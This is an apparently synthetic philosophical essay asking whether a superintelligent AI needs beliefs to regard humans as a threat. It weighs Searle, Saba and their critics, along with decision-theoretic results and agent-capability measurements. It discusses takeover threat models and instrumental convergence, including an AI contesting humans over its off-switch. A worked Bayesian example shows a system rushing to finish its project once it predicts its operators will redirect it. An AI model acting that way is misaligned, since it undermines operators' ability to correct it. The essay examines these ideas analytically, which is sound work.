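# Would a superintelligent AI need beliefs to regard humans as a threat?

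## What do "belief" and "threat" mean in this question?

Debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on whether a machine could be hostile to people. The machine is usually a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains of interest. The philosopher John Searle and the AI researcher Walid Saba have both argued that hostility requires beliefs and desires, that machines have neither, and that a machine therefore cannot be anyone's enemy. Others reply that a machine with a goal and good predictions may act against people if it predicts that they will stand in the way of that goal, whether or not its internal states count as beliefs or desires.

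"Belief" and "threat" can each mean several things. Someone who says machines have no beliefs may mean that they have no conscious experience, or that they have no faith in anything. Others who say machines do have beliefs may mean only that a car's software registers a pedestrian. These claims can all be true at once, so we need to distinguish the meanings before comparing the arguments.

### Four senses of "belief"

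The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines belief as the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case or regard it as true, and Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, give nearly the same definition. In this sense, we can believe that we have heads or that a coffee mug is on the desk. People often use "believe" to express some doubt, as in "I believe the shop is open", but the philosophical usage does not imply doubt. The definition leaves open what taking something to be true consists in, and four answers to that question matter for machines.

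A belief may be a conscious conviction. A Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and tells nobody may behave like any loyal citizen. He is a dissenter at least partly because of the disapproval he feels and the words he forms in silence. The philosopher Declan Smithies goes further and identifies believing with feeling conviction, or being prone to feel it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Searle set a weaker requirement in 1992, that a mental state be at least potentially conscious. Other theorists reject even that. They argue that if speaking a language takes knowledge of its grammatical rules, then speakers hold many beliefs that they cannot bring to mind. In the conscious sense of belief, a machine has beliefs only if it has experiences, and skilled performance may not settle whether it does.

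People also speak of believing *in* something, which means a commitment or trust that goes beyond the evidence. A woman who stands by a friend accused of theft before she has heard his side believes in him. Miller's Book Review's *Machines Don’t Believe. Is That Our Secret Advantage?* uses this sense. It traces the Latin *credo* to setting one's heart on something, and argues that a believer depends on what he believes and can be hurt when it fails him. It concludes that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no such stake and so believe nothing, "any more than an ATM believes your bank balance". But the balance an ATM reads still determines whether it dispenses cash, even though the machine has no stake in it.

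The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen makes a related distinction between "mundane" and "groupish" beliefs, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief. Mundane beliefs, such as that the light switch is to the left, guide everyday action and tend to succeed when they are true. Groupish beliefs, such as that God is a Trinity, signal membership of a group, whether or not they are true. If he is right, a machine could lack all groupish beliefs and still carry out everyday tasks.

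Functionalists define a belief by its function, so a belief could exist in neurons or in circuits. Perception and inference produce the belief, which combines with a desire to produce an intention to act. Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, take this view and count a self-driving car's information about obstacles in the road as belief. When the car's cameras detect a pedestrian, for example, the car forms an internal state that represents a person ahead. Given the goal of hitting nobody, this state makes the car brake, and it changes if the person steps back onto the pavement. Ma and Valton add that readers who object to the word "belief" can use "belief-like states" instead, with "marginal loss of significance" for their argument. A belief-like state, then, is an internal state that represents how the world is, changes with evidence and guides action, whether or not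 it is conscious.

It is unclear how simple a system can be and still have beliefs. Certain marine bacteria contain magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downward toward the north, so bacteria that swim north along it reach deeper water, away from the surface oxygen that is toxic to them. The philosopher Fred Dretske would call the magnet a representation, but he denied that the bacteria have full beliefs, because they lack an integrated set of such systems and do not learn by association. Where exactly to draw the line seemed to him a matter of terminology.

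The remaining sense defines belief by what an observer can predict. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes a method of prediction he calls the intentional stance. You treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, you might predict that a chess computer won't take your knight because it "knows" that it would lose a rook in the exchange. Dennett holds that a system is a believer if this method reliably predicts much of its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to being one. He counts clams and even thermostats as believers, though very poor examples.

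One objection to the intentional stance is that it applies to everything. We could predict that a lectern will stay put by saying it "believes" it is at the centre of the civilised world and "wants" to remain there. Dennett answers that we already knew it would stay, so ascribing beliefs to it adds no predictive power. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder objection. He imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. They would not need to ascribe beliefs to us, which seems to imply that we are believers only to less intelligent observers. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. Countless different finger movements count as ordering 500 shares of General Motors, and the market responds to the order whichever movements the broker makes. Whether the intentional stance works is a matter of fact, even though anyone may choose whether to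 take it.

This sense and the functional one converge as systems grow more complicated. If Dennett's thermostat had eyes, some knowledge of geography and a choice of fuel suppliers, its inner states would have to become richer for the predictions to keep succeeding. The two senses can still differ. A chess program may bring its queen out early in almost every game, although nothing stored in it has the content "get the queen out early". An observer could usefully ascribe that belief to the program, but an engineer would not find it inside. In *Do AIs have beliefs?*, Vogt (2024) calls those who reserve belief for human minds traditionalists, and those who grant it wherever it best explains behaviour ascriptionists. She also describes a moderate ascriptionism, which keeps part of the explanatory test but still takes the mind into account.

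### Credence, goals and direction of fit

Beliefs come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief written as a probability, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. The standard way to measure it is with bets. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times more likely to be open than closed should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if it is open and nothing if it is closed, so her credence is 0.75. *The Next Swan* explains that the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who developed this approach in the 1920s, took the number to measure what a person would do rather than the strength of a feeling. Credence can also differ from plain belief. The holder of one lottery ticket may put the chance of losing at 0.9999 and still regard the matter as open. A machine that worked only with probabilities might therefore have all it needs to make a decision without being convinced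 of anything.

Ramsey also supplied a rule for deciding, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an act by the person's credence that the act will lead to it, then adds up the results. At least as a useful approximation, a person will choose the act with the highest total.

The rule needs values as well as credences. Ramsey called belief "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer", but a traveller with a map still needs a destination. Philosophers call this difference between beliefs and desires "direction of fit", and usually explain it with Elizabeth Anscombe's story of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows and writes down what he buys. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, points out that when the list and the basket disagree, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's list in that they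 should match the world, whereas desires are like the shopper's list in that the world should match them.

Philosophers dispute what the direction-of-fit metaphor literally means. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reject attempts to use it to define the two states, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) finds little sign of agreement. A modest version is enough for the question about machines, namely that a person is mistaken if they believe something false, but not if they want something that isn't yet true.

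For machines, "goal" is a safer word than "desire" because it implies no feeling, whereas some theories tie desire to pleasure. A goal is an outcome that a system's choices reliably tend to bring about. This is close to the theory of desire that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most widely held, which says that to want something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. Critics object that a woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter but doesn't want to. A common reply is that a creature wants an outcome if it tends to do whatever it *believes* is likely to produce that outcome, which makes belief part of the definition of desire. If the goals that make a machine dangerous are flexible in this way, those who say that it needs "only a goal and good predictions" have already granted it something like belief, and the disagreement is over whether it counts as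 belief.

Beliefs alone, however, determine very little about behavior. Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Materialism, Then and Now*, recalls an example that Peter Geach published in 1957. When we predict how a gardener who expects rain will behave, we assume that he is not a disgruntled servant who wants the garden ruined. Such a servant could share all of the gardener's beliefs about the weather and do the opposite. Similarly, no belief about humans, however unflattering or accurate, is hostile unless an AI uses it to pursue a goal.

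### Malice, threat judgement and competition

"Regarding humans as a threat" covers at least three attitudes. Malice is wanting someone harmed for its own sake. A threat judgement is a prediction that someone will make the system less likely to achieve a goal unless it acts. Seeing someone as a competitor means seeing them as another user of the same scarce resource, whether or not either side intends harm.

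The same gardener might have a row of lettuces and some slugs. If he is malicious, he wants the slugs to suffer and would salt them even in an empty yard, but most gardeners are not like that. An ordinary one might put the chance of a good crop at 0.3 if he does nothing and at 0.8 if he sets traps. If a crop is worth 10 to him and the traps cost 1, then by Ramsey's rule doing nothing is worth 3 (0.3 × 10) and trapping is worth 7 (0.8 × 10 − 1), so he sets the traps. This calculation doesn't include hatred, so he could set them even if he found slugs beautiful.

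The two gardeners' traps are equally deadly to the slugs, but the gardeners differ in what would make them stop. If the slugs lost their taste for lettuce, the ordinary gardener would have no reason to trap them, while the malicious one would carry on because he wants to harm them. Philosophers would say that the malicious gardener desires the harm intrinsically, for its own sake, and the ordinary gardener desires it instrumentally, as a means to protect his lettuce. A desire can be both, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep. Similarly, a gardener who has lost three crops may well have come to enjoy the trapping.

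Competition requires even less, because it is a relation between users and a resource and can exist before either user has represented the other. The slugs that eat the gardener's lettuces are his competitors, even if neither he nor they have any opinion of the other. If he paves the damp corner where they shelter to make room for a bench, they lose that ground even though he never predicted that they would hinder him. To *treat* someone as a competitor takes a little more, since the system has to register the other's use of the resource and allow for it. A threat judgement can also occur without competition, as when the gardener worries about his greenhouse because the children next door play football.

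Unlike slugs, people can bargain, retaliate and switch a machine off, and each of these affects what a machine would gain or lose by harming them. The gardener example shows only that someone can do serious harm without ill will. Whether a machine would be in the gardener's position depends largely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. If the thesis is true, a superintelligence whose final goal had nothing to do with humans could still come into conflict with them over electricity, land or its own off-switch.

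Each row below gives a hypothesis about what one kind of hostility requires. Commitment beyond the evidence is not listed separately because, although a feud or a creed can contribute to malice, hostility based on a prediction or a shared resource requires neither. An observer could ascribe beliefs in Dennett's sense in any of the three cases if doing so improved the observer's predictions.

| Way of regarding humans | Sense of belief it seems to need | What else it seems to need |
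|---|---|---|
| Malice | Conscious conviction, if wanting harm for its own sake requires feeling; otherwise a belief-like state | Harm to humans as a goal in itself |
| Threat judgement | A belief-like state about what humans will do, held with some credence | Any goal that humans could hinder |
| Competition | None for the competition to exist; a belief-like state for treating humans as competitors | A scarce resource that both sides use |

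## Why do some say that a machine without beliefs cannot be hostile?

John Searle gave the best-known version of this argument in The New York Review of Books in October 2014, in a review of two books that included *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom had warned that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy them. Searle called this "not a real danger", arguing that computers have no motives of their own. He wrote that it is easy to imagine a conscious mind programming robots to kill every human they recognise, but he denied that a computer could set out to do such a thing by itself.

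### Why a motive might need a mind

Searle's reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. If a malicious superintelligence is to be a danger to us, its malicious motive must be real.
2. Only something conscious can have a real motive.
3. Computers are not conscious.
4. So there is no danger that superintelligent computers will set out on their own to destroy us.

Searle thought that for most purposes it doesn't matter whether a computer is conscious, as long as it can do the task, such as flying a plane or winning at chess. He made an exception for malice, writing that "without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real."

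The second premise comes from Searle's theory of what makes a mental state about something, a property philosophers call intentionality. A desire for chocolate, for example, is about chocolate. The word "chocolate" on a shopping list is too, but in Searle's view only because someone can read it. He held that real mental states do not depend on a reader, and that every such state is at least potentially conscious. On this view, a man can have a motive he has not noticed, such as an envy of his brother that he would recognise if his wife pointed it out, but a thing that is never conscious of anything cannot have motives.

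Searle supported the third premise with a 1980 thought experiment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room with a book of English instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and by following the instructions he passes back answers so good that they assume someone in the room speaks Chinese, though he still doesn't understand any of it. Searle argues that a computer running a program does nothing more than he does, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

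Thirty years later, Searle drew a broader conclusion, that a program is not enough for consciousness or intentionality. According to the encyclopedia, the original argument does not directly support this. Someone could hold that a program can understand Chinese without being conscious, or that a robot could be conscious and have desires, as a dog does, without understanding any language. In the 2014 review, Searle relied mainly on a different argument, which he had developed in the 1990s and thought more fundamental.

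### Does a calculator really calculate?

This second argument depends on Searle's distinction between observer-independent and observer-relative features. Mountains and molecules are observer-independent because they exist whatever anyone thinks about them. Money and marriages are observer-relative because they exist only because people have certain attitudes. If humanity went extinct, a ten-pound note would keep its weight but lose its value, so it has both kinds of feature.

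Searle put computation in the same class as the value of the note. The word "computer" originally meant a person who did sums, and when such a person adds 2 and 2, she is adding whether or not anyone else knows it. When a pocket calculator does the sum, its circuits pass through electrical states that are as real as mountains, but according to Searle these states amount to addition only because people interpret them that way. He took the same view of information. In a reply to Luciano Floridi, whose book he had reviewed alongside Bostrom's, he wrote in The New York Review of Books that books, computers and temperature gauges contain information only in a sense that derives from conscious minds.

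The philosopher John Preston reconstructs the argument as follows. Computation is defined by syntax, that is, by rules for handling symbols according to their form. Whether something counts as a symbol depends on an observer, so whether something counts as computing does too. But what a mental state means does not depend on an observer. Computation alone can therefore never give a machine states that mean something, just as printing a larger number on a banknote cannot make the paper heavier.

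Several philosophers deny that computation depends on an observer. Searle had claimed that even the molecules in a wall could be interpreted as running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in their movements matches the structure of the program. Ned Block, David Chalmers and John Haugeland all replied, in somewhat different ways, that such a match is not enough. If you press 2 + 3 on a calculator instead of 2 + 2, it will show 5 instead of 4, even if nobody reads the display. You can't type a different letter into a wall and get a different document. Georges Rey added that physics has no definition of a logical "1", but that this does not make logical 1s depend on observers. Physics has no definition of a predator either, but a hawk is a predator whether or not anyone is there to see it hunt.

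These replies are convincing about calculators, but Searle can still say that a calculator really does add and isn't conscious, which most people would accept. To show that a machine that really computes could also have real beliefs, his critics need a theory of meaning that doesn't require consciousness, and several have one. On one family of theories, a state inside a system represents kiwis if it has the right causal connections to kiwis, whether the system is made of neurons, silicon or water pipes. Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines do not literally add, and he thought that a state gets genuine content only through natural selection or learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his account would apparently grant beliefs to an artificial system that had learned in the right way, whether or not it was conscious. If any of these theories is correct,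 Searle's second premise is false.

Searle's third premise also leaves open the possibility of a conscious machine. He observed that a computer model of a heart pumps no blood, whereas an artificial heart does, even without muscle tissue. An artificial brain would likewise have to reproduce whatever in real brains causes consciousness, and he allowed that engineers might do this with completely different materials. In The Hedgehog Review (2014), Ned O'Gorman objected that even an artificial heart copies only some of what a heart does. It pumps, but it may not skip a beat in a moment of terror. He preferred to place models and duplicates on a continuum, in which case there may be no sharp point at which an imitation of a brain becomes a brain.

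Searle's sympathisers accept that the reassurance is provisional. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine writes that a silicon machine might become conscious, but that nobody has any idea how to build one. For now, he says, our best computers are no more likely to rise up than our tables and chairs. Levine notes that Searle does not directly answer people who think consciousness emerges once information processing becomes complex enough. He doubts this view because a mouse can feel fear and his laptop can't. But that comparison counts against the view only if a laptop's processing is more complex, in the relevant way, than a mouse brain's, and Levine gives no reason to think it is.

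### Does the danger depend on the motive?

The most common reply is that even if Searle is right about all of this and no computer will ever have a real motive, it would make little difference to anyone's safety, because his first premise concerns the wrong kind of danger.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, replied within weeks. Searle had written that what matters are "the inner mental processes, not the external behavior". Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, answered that the reverse is true, because an AI's behaviour makes it dangerous. Driverless cars can already kill people, so Google went to great lengths to make its own safe, and a computer that ran the entire world economy could do far more damage. Searle's remark was about how to build an artificial brain, though, and someone who wants to create a mind has good reason to care about what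 goes on inside it, more than someone who wants to avoid being killed.

Bostrom had anticipated the objection. His definition of superintelligence was "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. In a footnote, he also did not assume that a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality". He thought it could, and named Searle as someone who disagreed, but he considered the question irrelevant to his book. Searle's review mentions neither passage, as Rob Bensinger pointed out in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, published in 2015 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

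Bensinger thought that Searle and the roboticist Rodney Brooks had both mistaken Bostrom's scenario for a film plot in which a computer becomes more like a human until it acquires pride and resentment, and then rebels. In the scenario that most interested Bostrom, a computer gets better at planning and scientific prediction without ever needing emotions. Companies have commercial reasons to build such a system. If it carries out whichever plan scores highest, it may end up treating people as resources or competition.

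Searle wrote that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, did not literally play chess, because it was not conscious of its queen or of anything else. Bensinger was willing to concede the word "play". He asked readers to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush them. They would want to know which positions Deep Blue tends to bring about, and how good it is at doing so, before they considered whether it meets the definition of a chess player.

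Chalmers proposed a general way to separate what a machine would do from what, if anything, it would be like to be one. In a paper on whether machine intelligence could grow explosively, he set aside objections like Searle's by measuring intelligence entirely by a system's behaviour, meaning its physical outputs and its dispositions to produce them. He argued that a system with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was truly intelligent or conscious. Measuring intelligence this way is a stipulation, and it cannot show that any such system is possible.

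Searle's argument therefore rules out malice at most. It does not rule out that a machine could judge humans to be a threat or compete with them, since neither requires ill will, just as a gardener can kill slugs without hating them.

Searle could answer that a computer has no goals either. He wrote that superintelligent machines would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, quotes a similar claim by the science writer Michael Chorost, that an AI can't want anything, let alone resist humans, until it has feelings. If this were true of goals in every sense, it would rule out threat judgements as well as malice. But it is true at most of wanting in a sense that includes feeling. A goal in the sense used here requires only that a system's choices reliably tend to bring about some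 outcome, as Deep Blue's choices tended to bring about positions in which its opponent lost.

Searle admitted that a program on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Häggström, in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, uses this concession to show that a machine without real desires could still act against humans. If a woman comes to want Manchester United to win the league, such a duplicate of her must contain some structure that plays the part of the new desire, or its behaviour would stop matching hers. Häggström calls this structure a "z-desire", with the "z" standing for zombie. If the woman could come to want humanity wiped out, the duplicate could form the corresponding z-desire, and it would then act as she would.

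### Could something mindless be that clever?

These replies show that a mindless superintelligence would be dangerous, but not that a mindless machine could become superintelligent. Bensinger conceded that nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule out that superintelligence requires it. A machine may have to be conscious to plan as well as people do. That would not be very reassuring, because any superintelligent machine would then be conscious, and Searle's reason for denying it real malice would no longer apply.

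The sceptic's best argument is that no computer will ever behave like a superintelligence. Searle could not easily argue this, because he had granted that a chip might match a human brain's behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith make the argument in *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, replying to Harris, a neuroscientist who considers machine superintelligence inevitable. They claim that computers will never emulate the intelligence of crows or rabbits, let alone that of humans.

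Landgrebe and Smith distinguish "logic systems", such as toasters, car radios and the solar system, from complex systems, such as animals. We can predict how a logic system will behave from logic and the laws of physics. An animal's parts change and interact in irregular ways, its behaviour depends on surroundings that never stay fixed, and nobody could measure the starting state of its brain precisely enough to predict what it will do next. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that a mathematical model can capture only the repeating patterns of such a system, such as the cycle of sleeping and waking. Since every AI system is an algorithm, and every algorithm is a piece of mathematics, they argue that no AI system can have intelligence, or a will, which we cannot model mathematically. They add that a will could not evolve inside a machine either, because we can recreate neither the environment in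 which human intelligence evolved nor the creatures that evolved in it.

Much of this argument depends on the word "emulate". A passenger jet flies well without being much like a bird, and engineers can build one without an equation that predicts a crow's behavior. Landgrebe and Smith may well be right that no such equation will ever exist. But a machine's danger depends on whether it can get results in the world, and Landgrebe and Smith grant that machines sometimes can. Machine translation works, they say, because its inventors built a system that approximates part of what human speakers produce closely enough to be useful. They don't show that such approximations could never produce dangerous planning.

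Their argument also depends heavily on their definition of intelligence. Following the philosopher Max Scheler, they count an act as intelligent only if it is sudden, new to the creature that performs it, and not the product of training or of trial and error. By that standard, a program that learned chess by playing millions of games against itself would not be intelligent, however often it won. People may define the word that way, but the definition can't be used to predict how well a trained system will perform. Similarly, if "will" means something more than a goal, machines may lack a will and still pursue goals.

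The point about unpredictable brains is more interesting, because a machine that judged humans to be a threat would have to predict their behavior. But it could do so without predicting every neuron, just as a shopkeeper with no model of her customers' brains knows that many of them will want umbrellas when it rains.

### Plans, sub-goals and truth

Walid Saba's argument is in one respect the most useful of the three, because it leads to a prediction we can check. In *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, a post on the blog of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Saba tries to calm an imaginary aunt who has heard on the news that AI may end the world. He discusses GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and cites research from that year, so he had the chatbots of that time in mind.

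Part of Saba's case resembles Searle's. Saba says that hurricanes and knives can cause harm, but people who fear superintelligence are afraid of something that *decides* to cause harm. He argues that deciding requires beliefs, desires and intentions, which logicians call BDI, and that language models have none of them. The replies to Searle apply here as well. A system may act as if it had decided to cause harm, even if it lacks what Saba thinks a real decision requires.

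He then gives a second argument, which does not depend on consciousness:

1. To cause harm deliberately, a system must devise a plan to achieve a goal, G.
2. The plan divides G into sub-goals, g₁, g₂ and so on up to gₙ.
3. Before it moves on to g₂, the system must know that it has achieved g₁.
4. To know this, it must know what is true now that was not true before.
5. Language models cannot tell what is true from what is not.
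6. So language models cannot cause harm deliberately.

Saba's example of G is the annihilation of humans, but steps 2 to 5 do not depend on that example. If the argument works, a language model cannot deliberately carry out any plan with several stages, even a harmless one.

Steps 3 and 4 are plausible. Suppose that an AI has to move a company's records to a new server. It must start the server, copy the records, check the copy and delete the originals. If it cannot tell whether the copying worked, sooner or later it will delete the only copy. (This would be a disaster for the company, so a system that fails Saba's test is not necessarily safe. It is only incapable of doing damage according to plan.)

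Checking each step and retrying failures can make a long plan much more likely to succeed. If a plan has ten steps, each with a 0.9 chance of success, a system that carries them out without checking will succeed with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the system can notice a failed step and retry it once with the same chance of success, each step fails only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.01. The whole plan then succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

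However, the system needs only a credence that g₁ is done, not knowledge. The credence must be high enough to make moving on worthwhile, and it must respond to evidence when things go wrong. People rarely have more than this. A cook who puts a cake in the oven is not certain that the oven is working, and he looks through the door after ten minutes.

That leaves step 5, for which Saba gives two reasons. One is that language models take in vast amounts of text and cannot decide which parts are true. This was a fair complaint about chatbots, which often repeat falsehoods, but it concerns a different ability from the one in step 4. It is hard to judge a claim about medieval history using only other people's writing, but easy to find out whether a file exists if you can look. Saba calls language models "passive", which is fairly accurate for a chatbot that only answers questions. But an *agent*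 is a language model with tools that let it run programs, open files or use a website. It receives the result of each action as new input, so it can test whether a sub-goal is complete.

His other reason is that such a model "only computes multiplication and weighted addition", so it cannot know anything, even about itself. The model does perform this arithmetic, but describing a system's smallest operations does not settle what the whole system can do. Chalmers once parodied this style of reasoning by arguing that following a recipe cannot be enough to make a cake, because recipes are only syntax, syntax is not enough to make anything crumbly, and cakes are crumbly.

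By 2026 there was direct evidence on whether language models can carry out long plans. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures them by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks they can complete. In May 2026 it estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person 16 hours or more, and warned that it could not reliably measure beyond that length with its current tasks. Two working days' worth of work requires finishing some parts before starting others and noticing when a part has gone wrong.

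Saba could respond in two ways, but his argument fails either way. If he accepts that these agents register which sub-goals they have achieved, step 5 is false. If he insists that they do not really *know* it, because real knowledge takes a mind, then they are completing long tasks without real knowledge, and step 3 is false. He also cannot easily say that his claim was only about the models of 2023. He wrote that the faults he listed come from the architecture and training of deep neural networks and have nothing to do with scale, and the agents of 2026 are still built around deep neural networks.

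The agents in the METR result still fail half the time. A plan to overpower humanity would also take far longer than 16 hours, and people would try to stop it. Software gives unusually clear feedback, since a program either runs or produces an error message, whereas an agent might wait months to learn whether it had deceived a government. A sceptic can still argue on these grounds that AI agents cannot yet carry out such a plan. But an argument about how long and how reliably agents can work does not support Saba's claim to Aunt Edna that language models "can never be harmful".

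## Can a machine do serious harm, or act effectively, without beliefs?

A process can do enormous damage without representing anything. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on invasive alien species defines them as species that human activity has brought outside their native habitat and that have become established and harm local wildlife. They have played a key role in 60% of the world's plant and animal extinctions and cost more than $423 billion a year, according to the *Media Release* (2023) for a global assessment by IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity. Some of these species, such as rats, may well have simple beliefs, but a vine can smother a forest and kill its trees without having any.

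Software can do the same. On 1 August 2012, a few customer orders triggered a defect in the program that Knight Capital, an American trading firm, used to send orders to the stock exchanges. The program could no longer register when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent more than 4 million orders while processing 212 customer orders, according to CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. The SEC, the American stock-market regulator, put the loss at more than $460 million, though early reports said about $440 million. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

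Walid Saba argued that a system cannot cause harm deliberately unless it can track which sub-goals it has achieved. Knight's router caused a disaster because it lacked even a belief-like state as simple as "this order is complete."

The router was also easy to stop, because it could not recognise a new obstacle and plan a way round it. Before the market opened, another Knight system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. The router would have done nothing to stop staff from acting on them, but nobody did. A single vine has the same limitation. If a gardener comes every April with weedkiller, the vine cannot predict the visit and protect its roots in March. Weeds do evolve resistance to weedkillers, but only over generations in which most of the plants die.

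### Why flexible success seems to need belief-like states

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes a maintenance robot that must either repair a broken machine itself or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, the robot should look for an engineer, but if the engineers have probably gone home, it should attempt the repair.

A robot with the fixed rule "always repair" would do well in some factories and badly in others. To choose well in all of them, it needs an internal state that varies with how hard the repair is and where the engineers are. That state must respond to evidence and affect what the robot does, so it comes close to being a belief-like state by definition.

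This argument is plausible but informal, and it doesn't rule out some clever arrangement that succeeds without such states. Several mathematical results are meant to close this gap.

### Acting as if one had beliefs

The earliest of these results extends Ramsey's method of measuring credence by bets. Ramsey sketched it himself, and the statistician Leonard Savage proved a fuller version in 1954. Both started from an agent's choices and asked what credences and values would explain them.

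Suppose an agent must choose between a prize if it rains tomorrow and the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn is red. It bets on rain when 60 of the urn's 100 balls are red, and on red when 70 are. It acts as if its credence in rain were between 0.6 and 0.7. More bets would narrow the range.

This works only if the agent's choices are consistent. It must not prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. If it would choose the train over the car when it knows rain is coming, and also when it knows rain isn't coming, it must choose the train when it doesn't know. Savage proved that an agent that meets these and several more technical conditions chooses as if it had a credence for every event and a utility, or numerical value, for every outcome. It always picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is Ramsey's total of values weighted by credences.

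The theorem establishes only that the agent acts as if it had these numbers. The agent may not store them anywhere, and its credences may be inaccurate. Richens and colleagues point out that we may be able to fit a world model (an internal representation from which a system can predict what its actions would cause) even to an agent that acts entirely at random. Such an agent behaves as if it valued every outcome equally, which is compatible with any beliefs.

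It can also be hard to separate an agent's beliefs from its values by looking at its choices. An agent that bets on rain when the prize is an umbrella may think rain is likely, or it may only want an umbrella if it rains. Savage avoided this problem by assuming that a prize is worth the same whatever else happens. But according to Richens and colleagues, most current AI systems do not meet his conditions.

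### A credence that changes without conviction

Some systems store credences explicitly, and the standard way to revise them is Bayes' rule. Suppose a system gives a credence of 0.10 to "the operators will redirect my project", then reads a notice that the project is due for a review. It puts the probability of such a notice at 0.9 if the operators will redirect the project and 0.3 if they won't, since some reviews are routine.

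Imagine 100 projects like this one. The operators will redirect 10 of them, and 9 of those 10 receive a notice. They will leave the other 90 alone, but 27 of those also receive a notice. Of the 36 projects with a notice, 9 will be redirected, so the system's new credence should be 9/36, or 0.25. In probabilities, the calculation is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27) = 0.25.

The system can make a threat judgement about its operators by arithmetic alone, without feeling or conviction. After the notice, it still assigns a probability three times as high to the project continuing as to the operators redirecting it, but its behaviour may change. Suppose that redirection would make it lose 10 units of whatever it pursues, and that finishing early would prevent this but lose 2 units. Before the notice, the expected loss from redirection was 1 unit (0.10 × 10), so finishing early would have lost more than it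 saved. Afterwards the expected loss is 2.5 units (0.25 × 10), so finishing early is the better option.

### What a capable agent's choices reveal

Savage's theorem assumes that an agent is consistent, but a consistent agent can still be wrong. Richens and colleagues instead ask what must be true of any agent that can achieve a wide range of goals.

Richens and colleagues consider an agent in a simplified world with a finite number of states. The agent always sees which state the world is in, it can get from any state to any other, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. Each goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger, or a choice between such sequences. They assume nothing about the agent's design or training except that it does not choose its actions randomly. They require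 only that, for every goal with up to n sub-goals, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest that any agent could achieve. If δ is 0.1, the agent's probability of success is at least 90% of the best possible.

They prove that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the probabilities that govern its world. If an action really has a certain result with probability p, the estimate will be wrong by at most

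√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With p at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for an agent that can handle 101 sub-goals, and about 0.02 for one that can handle 1,001. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore contain a more accurate model.

The proof uses something like the bets on rain. Suppose a sticky door opens 70% of the time when the agent pushes it, and we want to discover this figure from the agent's behaviour. We let the agent choose between two goals, both of which involve pushing the door ten times. The first is met if the door opens at most r times, and the second if it opens more than r times. The agent's first move commits it to one of the goals.

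A competent agent chooses "more than 2" if r is 2 and "at most 9" if r is 9. It switches when r reaches 7, because the probability that the door opens at most 6 times is 0.35, and the probability that it opens at most 7 times is 0.62. We can infer from the switch that the door opens about seven times in ten. An imperfect agent might switch slightly early or late, but one that switched much too early or late would fail too often to meet the assumption. Because the agent has to succeed with a real door, the figure we infer describes that door, which Savage's theorem could not guarantee.

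Richens and colleagues also show that short-sighted agents don't need such a model. If every goal must come true immediately after the agent's first action, an observer can't work out the probabilities even from perfect performance. An agent that has to get through one of two doors on its first try needs to know which door is more likely to open, but not how likely it is to open.

They tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. However long they trained their agents, the agents always failed some goals completely, which violated the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

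### How far the theorem reaches

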